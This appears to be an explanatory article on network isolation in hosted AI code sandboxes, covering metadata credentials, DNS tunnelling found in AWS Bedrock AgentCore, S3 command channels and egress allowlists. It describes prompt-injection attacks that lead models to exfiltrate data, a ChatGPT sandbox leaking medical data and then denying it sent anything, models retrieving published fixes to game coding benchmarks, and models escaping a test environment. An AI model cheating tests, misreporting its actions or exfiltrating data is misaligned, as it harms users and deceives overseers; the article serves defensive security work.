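# Network access from hosted AI sandboxes: outbound traffic, cloud metadata services and lateral movement

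## What code in a hosted AI sandbox can reach

AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can write programs and run them during a conversation. In a hosted service, the programs run in the provider's data centre inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, memory and network connections the code can use. Network access varies by provider, from none to the whole internet. The choice matters because, unlike a laptop, a cloud machine runs alongside other customers' machines and a service that issues temporary passwords for the cloud account.

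Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of last year's sales and asks which region grew fastest. A language model can read a few rows and comment on them, but summing thousands of rows is better done by a program. So the assistant writes a short Python script, the sandbox runs it, and the model uses the output to write the answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this simple loop underlies "a surprising fraction of real-world agent deployments". Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes how Claude does this for CSV and Excel files in a Linux container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and common data-analysis libraries preinstalled. OpenAI explains its hosted sandboxes with nearly the same example, in which the agent uses Python to add the amounts 10, 20 and 30 from a file.

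Running code on the provider's machine is sensible because someone with only a phone can have the work done, and a script that goes wrong damages a disposable machine instead of a laptop full of personal files.

The sales script doesn't need network access because the spreadsheet is already in the sandbox, but small changes to the request can make it necessary. If the user wants the totals in euros at today's rate, the script has to fetch the rate. If the file is in an unusual format, the script may need a library that isn't installed and has to be downloaded.

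### The path of a packet

Suppose the script fetches an exchange rate from a site such as api.example.com. It must first turn that name into an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. It gets the address from DNS, the internet's directory of names. This lookup sends traffic out of the sandbox before the script connects to the site.

The script then passes its data, split into packets, to what looks like an ordinary network card but in a virtual machine is software. Majkowski's *Virtual networking 101* describes the setup at the internet company Cloudflare, which uses the program Firecracker to run microVMs, which are small, fast-starting virtual machines that each have their own kernel (the core of an operating system). A packet leaving the microVM reaches the host, the machine underneath, through a virtual interface called a tap device. The host typically acts as router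 and firewall, and forwards the packet or drops it. The host is the first point on the path that the code inside the microVM does not control.

Snowflake, a data company that runs its customers' Python in sandboxes, gives a fuller account in *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026). Each outbound packet goes through two checks. First, a small program in the host's kernel compares the packet's destination with a list compiled for that job, and drops the packet if its destination is not listed. An approved packet then travels to an egress proxy in an outer wrapper marked with the number of the policy that allowed it. Egress is traffic that leaves the sandbox, whatever its destination, and a proxy is a server that forwards traffic for other machines. The egress proxy checks the packet again, against a signed copy of the policy, and replaces the sandbox's private address with a public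 one of its own. Snowflake repeats the check because its engineers assume that an attacker may have taken over the host, which would make the host's own filter useless. The host-side check adds little delay, taking under 50 microseconds even at the 99th percentile.

A proxy setting inside the sandbox is a much weaker control than a block at the network layer. Many programs find their proxy by reading an environment variable, and *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding models, notes that the model can see and unset such variables. The sandboxes it describes therefore block direct traffic at the network layer, which code inside the sandbox cannot change.

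### Four places it can arrive

Without a filter, a packet from the sales script can reach the internet, the metadata service, one of the provider's internal services or another customer's sandbox.

The most obvious thing the code can reach is the internet. That includes exchange-rate sites, package registries (the public stores from which programmers download libraries), and any server an attacker has rented to receive stolen data such as sales figures. An agent can also damage other people's systems through its behaviour or the volume of its requests, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives as one reason for its network controls.

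A cloud provider's metadata service gives software on a cloud machine facts about that machine, such as its name and network. The service has a fixed address, usually 169.254.169.254. This address is link-local, meaning it works only on the immediate network link, so nobody elsewhere on the internet can send a packet to it. The service also gives out credentials. Clouds grant permissions to machines as well as to people, and the identity that a provider attaches to a sandbox is called its execution role. If that role may read a company's stored files, so may any code that obtains the role's temporary credentials. The original reason for this arrangement was a good one. *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that developers no longer had to leave long-lived passwords on their machines. AWS relied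 on the address being reachable only by software on the machine, but in a sandbox that software includes code the assistant has just written.

Attackers have known about this address for years. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cloud Instance Metadata API*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists several pieces of malware that query it for credentials, and notes that the start-up scripts stored there can contain further secrets. An outsider who wants those credentials has to trick a server into requesting them, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). For instance, a website that fetches pictures from links may fetch the metadata address if someone submits it as a link and the site doesn't block it. Sandboxed code doesn't need to trick a server because it is already on the machine. Newer versions of the service require a session token first, but a program on the machine can request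 the token itself.

Blocking only the familiar IPv4 metadata address may not be enough. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* explains that Amazon's metadata service also has an IPv6 address, which works on machines with IPv6 enabled. Every *Arctic-SWE* sandbox tries three metadata addresses at start-up, and the run fails immediately if any of them responds.

Code in a sandbox may be able to reach the provider's internal services, such as databases, log collectors, file stores and the servers that build and ship software. Many companies connect these services through a service mesh, a layer of small proxies that routes, encrypts and authorises the traffic between them. Without authorisation checks, a service may accept any request from inside the network. An attacker who has compromised the sandbox could then naturally target a reachable internal service. Moving from one compromised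 system to the next in this way, over the network or with credentials found along the way, is called lateral movement.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM researchers found several of these conditions in two live proprietary systems tested in 2025. The first was a platform where users build their own chatbots, and its tools included a Python interpreter. Its container did not restrict outbound traffic, and its settings listed the addresses of internal services. The second was an assistant that fixes bugs on GitHub. From its container, the testers could reach cloud storage that held copies of the code repositories registered with the assistant.

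Code in one sandbox may also be able to reach another tenant's sandbox. Tenants are customers who share a provider's infrastructure, and their sandboxes may run side by side on one host. Blocking a sandbox's outbound traffic does not stop other sandboxes from connecting to it. *Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service for training AI agents whose operators had blocked outbound traffic from some sandboxes but had left the interface that receives commands without a password. In a live check, an unrelated container on the same system ran commands inside those sandboxes. The operators then required a separate token for each sandbox and restricted who could connect to it. With traffic restricted in both directions, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. These were training machines, not the sandboxes of rival customers, and *Sandman* does not claim to withstand a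 malicious co-tenant. Data can also leak between tenants without a network. On the chatbot platform, Eykholt and colleagues found files left over from earlier sessions.

### Who might be hostile

The user might be. Anyone can open an account, upload a harmless spreadsheet as a pretext, and ask for code that explores the machine.

The spreadsheet might be malicious even if the user is honest. For example, a spreadsheet from a supplier might contain text telling AI assistants to send the file somewhere. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document or web page as if it were an instruction. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of a coding assistant that sets up a project from the web, reads a planted line in the project's description, and downloads and runs a malicious program. They conclude that security engineers should regard the model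 as an "untrusted code generator".

A third party might have tampered with a library that the script loads, even if the script and the spreadsheet contain nothing malicious and the user means no harm.

A model may also pursue its task by means that nobody intended. *Arctic-SWE* deals with models that learn by fixing real bugs in public software, where the finished fix is usually online. A model that fetches the fix earns the reward without doing the work, and training then makes it more likely to do so again. Package registries can also lead to the published fix, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026), another training report. In the most serious case so far, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

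At the network interface, the host sees only packets from a sandbox, so it cannot tell whether a malicious user, injected text or a tampered library caused them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) therefore designs for the worst case, in which a successful injection gives the attacker control of everything the agent does next. The paper makes an architectural argument without measured attack rates, and it also counts ordinary model error as a threat. Which network routes matter depends on the attacker. A malicious user already has the files they uploaded and gains nothing by smuggling them out, but lacks the provider's credentials and other people's data. An attacker who uses injected text or a tampered library is targeting an honest user, so an open path to the internet may be all they need to steal that user's data.

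### Running strangers' code on purpose

Hosted sandboxes are designed to let customers run code of their choosing on the provider's servers. In most other software, a stranger's ability to do this is called remote code execution, and engineers rank it among the worst flaws a program can have. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quotes OpenAI's rules for outside researchers who report flaws. Under those rules, running code inside the Python sandbox does not count as a finding because it is "an intended product feature". Researchers who believe they have escaped the sandbox must supply system details to show it.

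Security teams usually put much of their effort into keeping hostile code from running at all. That defence is missing in a hosted AI sandbox, so everything depends on what the code can reach once it runs. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, by senyuuri, begins a lesson on testing AI platforms with this point. It also points out that because jobs run all day, the provider's log of a job looks normal whatever the job did.

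Developers do not always see the difference. The team behind the GitHub assistant told Eykholt and colleagues that it had trusted the existing cloud infrastructure because ordinary applications had run there safely. On the chatbot platform, the testers asked for code that would open a remote connection to the machine. The model generated a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

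### A strong machine with an open route

A sandbox involves two kinds of isolation, and people can easily assume that having one means having both. The first, compute isolation, keeps code away from the host's kernel and other programs' memory. An ordinary container provides weak compute isolation because it shares the host's kernel, so one kernel bug can be enough for code to escape. gVisor, a sandboxing system, puts a substitute kernel between the code and the real one. A microVM has its own kernel; the sandbox company E2B starts one in under 200 milliseconds.

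Network isolation controls where packets may go, which neither gVisor nor a microVM does on its own. The sales script could run in a flawless microVM and still post the spreadsheet to a stranger's server without escaping the sandbox. gVisor's *Security Model* states that an attacker has no need to escape if a vulnerable service is reachable over the network, and that operators should apply network controls separately. The Beam developers do so with a component that filters traffic in the same way whether the sandbox is gVisor or a microVM. A finished product can also have one protection without the other. *SideKernel* (2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers and compares it with four similar tools. The SideKernel sandbox is the only one of the five without fine-grained blocking of outbound traffic.

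Code that escapes to the host may also be able to switch off the host's filter. Perhaps more often, the filter was never on. *Sandman* reports a check in which all six containers labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet, because only a modified version of the underlying software enforced the label.

### Three designs

Providers broadly take one of three approaches to network access. They can give the sandbox no network, as Anthropic does with its code execution tool. They can let it reach only destinations that the provider or customer has put on an allowlist. Or they can give it open internet access, provided that it contains nothing worth stealing. OpenAI offers settings for all three. Outbound access is on by default, but a developer can turn it off or restrict it to a list of between one and a hundred exact host names.

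According to a rule of thumb that Podala Narasimha takes from Willison and Meta, serious harm usually requires one session to combine untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate with or change outside systems. An assistant that reads other people's files can hardly avoid untrusted input, so the choice is which of the other two to limit. Cutting off network access removes outside communication, an allowlist narrows it, and the open design tries to remove the sensitive material instead.

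Supporters of closed, allowlisted and open sandboxes disagree about how much work a closed sandbox can do. *Avalon-M1* describes switching the network off where possible, but reports that some tasks needed packages or downloaded models. They also disagree about whether an allowlist is a real barrier, since OpenAI itself warns developers that injected instructions can send data out through an approved domain. In an open sandbox, code could send out the spreadsheet it is working on, which has to be in the sandbox and may be the most valuable thing there. Another dispute is whether sandboxed code should hold any credentials, or whether a credential broker outside the sandbox should keep them and add them to approved requests. Anthropic's code execution tool doesn't let developers change the network setting, while OpenAI lets them choose and defaults to open access.

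## No network access, and what tests of Amazon's sandbox found

Anthropic says it switched the network off in Claude's code execution tool for security. The sales script runs normally without network access, but a hostile script can do less harm. For example, text hidden in a supplier's spreadsheet might lead the model to write code that collects customers' names and posts them to a stranger's server. The code would collect the names, but the connection would fail and the names would stay on a disposable machine. This protection works wherever the hostile code came from, even if nobody notices the attack.

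The attacker also can't direct the code while it runs. Many attacks begin with a small piece of code that contacts the attacker's server for instructions, because the attacker can't know beforehand what the machine contains. Without a connection, the attacker has to write the whole attack in advance and guess which files it will find, and never learns whether it worked. Hostile code can still delete files in the sandbox or falsify the sales totals, but blocking network access mostly keeps the harm inside the machine.

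A closed network is also fairly easy to check, because any reply from outside is a fault. A sandbox can test for this when it starts, much as the *Arctic-SWE* sandboxes do with metadata addresses. An allowlist is harder to check because engineers have to judge every destination, and judge it again when the site changes.

### Keeping test scores honest

Developers often test coding models on real bugs in public software. As with the training tasks described earlier, a model with network access can look up the published fix.

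In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how often this happens. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an auditing model that read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a test of this kind. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the published fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% it found the fix in the project's version history, which was included with the task. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

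In one task based on a bug from 2019, the agent couldn't reproduce the bug because the program installed in the sandbox was newer than the fix. It reasonably inferred that someone had already solved the problem, and went looking for the solution.

Jain then reran the test, replacing the project's history with a single snapshot before each attempt and blocking all network access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, so an evaluator who had tested only that model would have seen little reason to restrict anything. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points and Composer 2.5 lost 7.5.

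Jain changed the history and the network together, so these figures don't show how much the network contributed. The audit suggests the network mattered more for Opus, which went to the web about six times as often as to the history, but an agent that finds one route closed may try the other. The network also remained open to package registries, which *Avalon-M1* warned can lead to the published fix. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, because agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

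There is some evidence about the effect of restricting network access alone. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI blocked models from reaching Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the tests they were taking, and performance fell by about 15%. Islo Labs' *reward-hack-bench* is a smaller and more artificial experiment with eight tasks, four from SWE-bench and four from a set of security puzzles. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on every trial with open networking and on none under the right network policy, which didn't hurt its honest solutions. However, Islo Labs had put a route to the published solution in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a network policy can stop cheating but not how common cheating is.

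Evaluators could instead block only the sites that host the answers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the version history and blocking five GitHub addresses, with a warning that these fixes may not be comprehensive. The warning seems justified, since one agent Jain observed found a copy of the test on a mirror site, including the hidden checks and the official fix. A closed network also blocks mirror sites that evaluators don't know about.

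Some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses documentation and the rest of a real project's environment. Cutting network access would remove part of the task in those tests, so Jain doesn't conclude that every test should run offline.

### What a closed sandbox gives up

As of late 2026, Claude's code execution tool, Google Cloud's Code Execution and the data analysis feature in ChatGPT all block sandboxed code from making ordinary internet requests. OpenAI's open default, described earlier, applies to the sandboxes it hosts for developers, not to data analysis in ChatGPT.

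The most common drawback of having no network access is probably that users can't install more software. Claude's container has only the libraries that Anthropic installed beforehand. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes the same restriction, which Google partly offsets by preinstalling more than a hundred libraries, for uses ranging from machine learning to chess. Several are for making web requests, but they can't reach the web from the sandbox. A user whose file needs a library outside the list has to do without it or convert the file elsewhere.

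A sandbox without network access also can't fetch live data, such as the day's exchange rate. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* advises users to upload outside data or connect a source, such as Google Drive, before asking for the analysis. Models sometimes try to use the network anyway. In *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a user complains that ChatGPT kept trying to read Apple's developer documentation from an offline sandbox.

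Providers have eased these losses by having their own services fetch packages and files. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) reports that in January ChatGPT's sandbox could install Python and JavaScript packages through an OpenAI proxy, although ordinary outbound requests still failed. A separate tool could download a file from the web into the sandbox. When Willison asked about air quality in Los Angeles over twenty years, ChatGPT found an official spreadsheet, downloaded it with this tool and analysed it with Python.

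A download tool could let data out of the sandbox, because code or injected text might request a page on an attacker's site and put the user's secrets in the web address. Willison tried to build such an address, and the tool refused it because it had not already appeared in the conversation. A related browsing tool accepted a short piece of added text but blocked a longer one that contained earlier messages. Willison thought the arrangement was safe but wondered whether an experienced security researcher could get around it.

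Anthropic's tool has a similar complication, because in its newer versions code in the sandbox can call other tools that the developer has given Claude. If one of those tools sends e-mail, a script may be able to send e-mail without a network connection. A developer therefore has to check the tools as well as the sandbox to know what data can leave the sandbox.

### Lookups that left Amazon's sandbox

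The best-documented failure of a closed sandbox involves Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for building and running AI agents. Its Code Interpreter component runs agent-written code in Firecracker microVMs. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode gives the code access to the whole internet. VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer sets up and controls. Sandbox mode needs almost no setup, and AWS originally advertised it as "complete isolation with no external access".

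On 1 September 2025, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust told AWS that Sandbox mode did not block all network access. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes how they ran code in Sandbox mode that tried to contact their own server. The connection failed, as it should have, but the server recorded a DNS lookup for its name.

Code in a sandbox can use DNS lookups to send data out, even though they are meant only for finding addresses. The sandbox sends each lookup to a resolver, a server that looks up names for other machines, and the resolver passes it to the server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run the responsible server and record every name requested. If code in the sandbox looks up a name that begins with a piece of stolen text, the resolver delivers the text to the domain's owner. The answer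 can carry a few characters back. This technique is called DNS tunnelling. A firewall that blocks every connection to the attacker's server doesn't stop it, because the sandbox never connects to that server.

AWS reproduced the finding within three days, then asked for proof that an attacker could get two-way control. BeyondTrust supplied it on 20 October. In the demonstration, a model read a spreadsheet containing planted instructions and wrote code that used DNS to fetch commands from the researchers and send back the results. With these commands the researchers listed the files that the sandbox's execution role could read in S3, Amazon's file storage service, and retrieved invented customer records, passwords for a payment service and revenue figures. The sandbox had failed to stop hostile code from fetching instructions or sending out stolen data, although the microVM itself was not breached.

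### How much fits in a lookup

A DNS tunnel is narrow, and its width determines what an attacker can steal. The part of a domain name between two dots can hold at most 63 characters. BeyondTrust put up to 60 characters of data in each lookup, written in base64, a code that represents any data with 64 ordinary characters. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so 60 characters carry

60 × 3/4 = 45 bytes.

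Suppose a set of temporary cloud credentials takes up 1,000 bytes. At 45 bytes per lookup, the code needs 23 lookups to send them. A 100,000-byte spreadsheet needs 2,223, and a megabyte about 22,000. At ten lookups a second, a speed chosen only for illustration, sending the credentials takes just over two seconds, a megabyte 37 minutes, and a gigabyte nearly 26 days.

Copying a company's entire file store this way would be very slow, and anyone watching the DNS traffic would have a good chance of noticing tens of thousands of strange names under one domain. Credentials are much easier to steal because they are small. The attacker may then be able to use them from another machine to copy the files over an ordinary connection, depending on what the execution role allows. Each DNS answer carries even less data into the sandbox, only three characters, but a command can be very short.

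An AI model can also summarize a large document so that it takes fewer lookups to send. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes the same gap in ChatGPT's code sandbox, which blocked direct connections but still resolved outside domain names. The researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms, the custom version sent the patient's name and its own medical assessment to the researchers' server, and the user saw no warning. At BeyondTrust's rate of 45 bytes per lookup, a 450-character assessment in plain English would need only ten lookups.

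ChatGPT said no when asked whether it had sent the data anywhere. According to Check Point Research, the model assumed that the sandbox could not send anything out, so it did not recognise the DNS lookups as a data transfer that it should resist or ask the user about. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Two large providers had, apparently independently, closed the obvious routes out of their sandboxes but left DNS open.

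### Three positions in eight months

AWS first treated the lookups as a fault. It deployed a fix on 1 November 2025, but on 17 November told BeyondTrust that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. On 23 December it decided not to fix the problem and to change its description of Sandbox mode instead. A week later it rated the problem 7.5 out of 10 on a standard severity scale and sent the researcher a $100 gift card.

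In a statement that BeyondTrust reproduces, AWS argued that the service was "operating as expected". It said that customers had asked for sandbox mode to let code reach S3, and that code has to look up S3's address before it can connect. AWS said customers who needed complete isolation should use VPC mode and control DNS there, which leaves part of the work to them.

The argument has some force, because a sandbox that has to reach a named service needs some form of DNS. But an operator can answer lookups for S3 and refuse the rest, which is roughly what AWS ended up doing. The changed description also did little for customers who had chosen Sandbox mode because of the old one and had no particular reason to read the documentation again.

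Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had meanwhile found the same problem and reported it to AWS on 17 November 2025, the day BeyondTrust learned of the rollback. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) describes how the group found it. The sandbox's metadata contained an address for uploading logs to S3, and the sandbox would have to look up domain names to upload anything there. The researchers first looked up an Amazon name, which resolved. They then tried Google's, which also resolved, although the sandbox didn't need it for its work and blocked direct connections to it. Finally, they put a harmless test phrase in a lookup for a domain they controlled, and the phrase reached their server.

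Unit 42 says that customers who believe a sandbox is isolated often give its execution role permissions they would never give to code with internet access. If the isolation then fails, through DNS or any other route, an attacker can steal more than they could from a sandbox that everyone knew was open. Unit 42 doesn't give figures for how many customers do this, but they have a clear incentive, since the appeal of Sandbox mode was that they could worry less about the code inside it.

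BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and Unit 42 followed on 7 April. AWS closed the DNS route after all on 15 April. BeyondTrust says only that the fix came after the public disclosure, so we can only infer whether publicity played a part. Its article now includes an update about the fix but still contains the older advice that AWS will not fix the problem, which may confuse anyone who reads only the end.

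AWS did not restore the original promise in its documentation. In May, AWS's *Resource management* described Sandbox mode as giving "limited external network access to AWS services" and named S3 as the service that code could reach. In August, AWS's Japanese documentation still described the mode as limited.

### One script in three modes

Eleven days after the fix, the cloud engineer Mariusz Gebala ran one script in all three modes from an AWS account in Frankfurt. The script tried to look up Amazon and outside domain names and then connect to them. Gebala (2026) reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that the work took six hours and cost eight cents.

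| Mode, as tested on 26 April 2026 | Connections that worked | Outside names resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The whole internet | Yes |
| Sandbox | S3 only | No |
| VPC, no DNS firewall | Private connections set up by the customer | Yes |
| VPC, with DNS firewall | Private connections set up by the customer | No |

In Public mode, the sandbox could reach the public internet. Sandbox mode resolved the names of four Amazon services but allowed connections only to S3, and DNS lookups for Google and GitHub failed. These results are consistent with BeyondTrust's statement that AWS had closed the DNS route.

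AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. Gebala tested it on a private network with no gateway to the internet. Attempts to connect to outside servers timed out, but the code could still look up Google's address. A virtual private cloud comes with Amazon's resolver, which by default will look up any name for any machine on the network, whether or not the machine can connect to anything outside. On 26 April, a customer who had moved from Sandbox mode to VPC mode for safety, and changed nothing else, had therefore reopened the gap that AWS had just closed.

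To close it, Gebala added a DNS firewall, which filters the lookups that the resolver will handle, and allowed only names belonging to Amazon's cloud. The same script then failed to look up Google but could still reach the Amazon service it was supposed to use. AWS had mentioned the DNS firewall in its advice to customers, so Gebala's result is consistent with that advice. But it also shows that customers need to do more than choose the mode, and that the remaining steps are easy to miss.

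An automatic check might miss them as well. AWS's compliance rule *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* flags any custom Code Interpreter in Public or Sandbox mode. Because it checks only the mode, it would presumably pass a VPC-mode interpreter with no DNS firewall and flag a Sandbox-mode one that can no longer resolve outside names.

The evidence for the VPC gap is a little weaker than the evidence against the old Sandbox mode. Gebala showed that outside names resolved but, unlike BeyondTrust and Unit 42, did not run a server to receive smuggled data. Still, a DNS tunnel only needs the resolver to query an outside server, which it has to do to resolve those names.

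In Gebala's test, Sandbox mode refused lookups that Unit 42 had described as working less than three weeks earlier. According to BeyondTrust, AWS closed the route on 15 April, eight days after Unit 42 published and eleven days before Gebala's test, so both accounts can be right about the same mode. Gebala's article gives a more complicated explanation. It suggests that AWS had tightened the mode before Unit 42 published, and that Unit 42 may have been describing Public mode under an older name. But Unit 42 lists all three modes by name, and reports that its sandbox blocked direct connections to outside servers, which Public mode would have allowed.

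### Storage that belongs to someone else

With DNS closed, Sandbox mode could still connect to S3, which is useful for a company that keeps its sales files there. But any AWS customer, including an attacker, can create a bucket in S3, which is a named container for files.

Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, written after the DNS fix, tested which buckets a sandbox could reach and found no limit. Code in Sandbox mode could read and write files even in buckets belonging to a customer in another organisation. Acting as the attacker, the company's researcher then left commands in a bucket, and the sandboxed code collected them and put the results in the same bucket. The researcher found this far easier than building a DNS tunnel. It also removes the tunnel's size limit, so a megabyte that would take about 22,000 DNS lookups can go in one upload.

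Sonrai Security found that the sandbox needed no execution role to send data to an attacker's S3 bucket, because the bucket's owner can open it to everybody or issue temporary links that let the holder read or write particular files. Gebala had considered a theft through S3 but assumed that it would work only if the role had permission to use the attacker's bucket, which would have let a customer prevent it by keeping the role's permissions narrow. Narrow permissions still limit what hostile code can take from the customer's own storage, but they don't stop it from sending out a spreadsheet that the user has just uploaded.

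Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS designed Sandbox mode to reach S3 and says so in the documentation. AWS also can't know which buckets each customer needs, and a sudden restriction could break work that depends on them. That is a fair defence, but it makes Sandbox mode seem closer to an allowlist whose single entry covers all of S3 than to a closed sandbox.

Code in a sandbox can work with files without network access if the provider moves them in and out. Anthropic places uploaded files in Claude's container before the code runs, then collects whatever the code has left in an output folder when a command finishes. Google accepts up to 100 MB of files with the request and returns any that the code creates. This is awkward for a company that already has a lot of data in S3, which may be why AWS's customers wanted a connection to it.

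For such customers, Sonrai Security recommends VPC mode with a gateway endpoint, a private route from the customer's network to S3. The customer can attach a policy to the endpoint that lists the buckets the code may use. If the policy lists only the customer's own buckets, the endpoint blocks requests to any other bucket, even a public one.

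## Approved destinations only, and how the filter works and fails

Sonrai Security's recommended endpoint policy allows only one service and a few named buckets. Coding assistants usually need a longer allowlist. To fix a bug in someone's project, an agent has to copy the project from a site such as GitHub, install the libraries it depends on, and probably check the documentation for one or two of them.

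An allowlist permits this work and still blocks most of the places an attacker would want to send data. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user asks Codex, the company's coding agent, to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report contains planted instructions to run a script that sends the project's latest change to an outside website. Unless somebody has approved that website, an allowlist stops the transfer just as a closed network would. The attacker then needs a route through one of the approved sites, which is usually much harder than renting a server.

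Blocked requests also leave a useful record. When the firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change that includes the address and the command that tried to reach it. In a sandbox with unrestricted network access, the same request would look like ordinary traffic.

Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, argues on behalf of Vercel, a web-hosting company that sells sandboxes, for limiting them to approved destinations. A developer can permit one storage bucket without permitting a whole cloud, and can change the permissions as the work proceeds, for example by allowing a package registry during setup and nothing once the model's code starts running. Vercel has an interest in this argument because it sells the firewall, but Willison also thought OpenAI's combination of no access by default and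 an optional allowlist looked sensible.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such restrictions hinder coding agents. It ran twelve agents on 89 tasks, three times each, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy modelled on common company rules. Under the policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The policy combined an allowlist with a mostly read-only file system and tight limits on administrator rights, so these figures don't show the effect of the allowlist alone.

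An intermediate test, which removed only administrator rights, suggests that the allowlist has a fairly small effect on success rates. The success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, fell from 71.9% to 56.6% in that test and to 53.9% under the full policy. Grok 4.5, running in its maker's own tool, fell from 82.0% to 73.0% in the intermediate test and scored 74.9% under the full policy. For these two agents, losing administrator rights seems to have caused most of the decline. However, the remaining restrictions raised Grok's bill for the whole set of tasks from about $82 to $123. Seven of the 89 tasks had no solution that complied with the full policy.

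### What three coding assistants allow

Claude Code, Codex and Copilot all offer an allowlist for agents that run in the cloud, but their defaults differ.

| Assistant | Default access while the agent works | What users can change | Traffic outside the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A list of about 200 entries | No access, their own list, or any domain | GitHub operations and connectors |
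| Codex | None | A preset list of about 70 domains, their own list, or any domain | Setup scripts |
| Copilot | A recommended list | Add domains or web paths, or turn off the list or the firewall | Setup steps and MCP servers |

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* calls Claude Code's default network access level "Trusted". Most of the destinations it allows are package registries, code-hosting sites and cloud services. OpenAI gives Codex's setup scripts full internet access, then turns it off before the agent starts. Copilot's list of allowed destinations includes package registries, operating-system downloads and the certificate authorities that programs use to check a website's identity.

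The last column matters because a developer who reads only the allowlist may think it covers everything. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect a model to outside tools. Copilot's firewall doesn't apply to MCP servers, and Claude Code's connectors send their traffic through Anthropic's servers instead of the sandbox's network. A developer has to check each MCP server or connector separately, as with the tools attached to a closed sandbox.

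These lists are long because nobody knows beforehand which libraries a project will need. Some entries are also very broad. Claude Code's list approves every domain under amazonaws.com, including any Amazon customer's S3 buckets, much like the open S3 access in AWS's Sandbox mode. Anthropic also passes the traffic through a security proxy that filters content, which may catch some misuse that the list permits.

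### One request, step by step

Suppose the sales script needs today's exchange rate from api.example.com, and the developer has put that name on the allowlist.

The script first looks up the name. A filter can read the whole name at this point and refuse to resolve it if it isn't approved. Vercel applies its allowlist to DNS this way, according to Tuttle. This blocks the kind of tunnel BeyondTrust found, except through lookups under approved domains. Some designs don't need DNS inside the sandbox, because the script gives the name to the egress proxy, which looks it up.

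Next, the script connects. With an ordinary proxy, the program requests a connection to api.example.com, and the proxy checks that name against the list. With Vercel's firewall, the host redirects every outgoing connection to the firewall, whether or not the program requests it. The firewall runs outside the microVM and retains the address the program was trying to reach.

A redirected connection has a numerical address but no name, so the firewall gets the name from TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A program starts a TLS connection with a message that normally includes the site's name in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). This field is unencrypted so that a machine hosting many sites can reply with the right certificate. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that if the SNI name is on the list, the firewall forwards the connection without decrypting it.

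Once the connection is encrypted, the filter can still read the addresses at each end and measure how much data passes between them, but it can't read which page the script requested, which account it used or what it sent. A small upload to api.example.com could look very much like a request for the exchange rate.

The site may reply that the rate has moved to a different address. The filter can't read this redirect either, but it doesn't need to if the script follows the redirect itself. The script has to open a new connection, and the filter checks that connection from the beginning.

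To decrypt and read the request, the filter must impersonate the website. It presents its own certificate for api.example.com, decrypts what the script sends, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Programs would normally reject that certificate, so the provider adds a certificate authority to the sandbox and configures programs there to trust it. The filter can then apply rules based on the type of request, the page and the account.

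Vercel and Cloudflare both create a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. If every sandbox trusted the same authority, anyone who stole its private key could impersonate websites to all of them. Cloudflare (2026) keeps each authority's private key in a process outside the sandbox.

### Why addresses are a poor list

A simpler filter would list IP addresses instead of domain names. This works well for a company's own database, which may keep one address for years, but badly for much of the web. Large services often change addresses, so the filter may block the exchange-rate site after its address changes. Many unrelated sites also share an address, so approving one site may let the others through.

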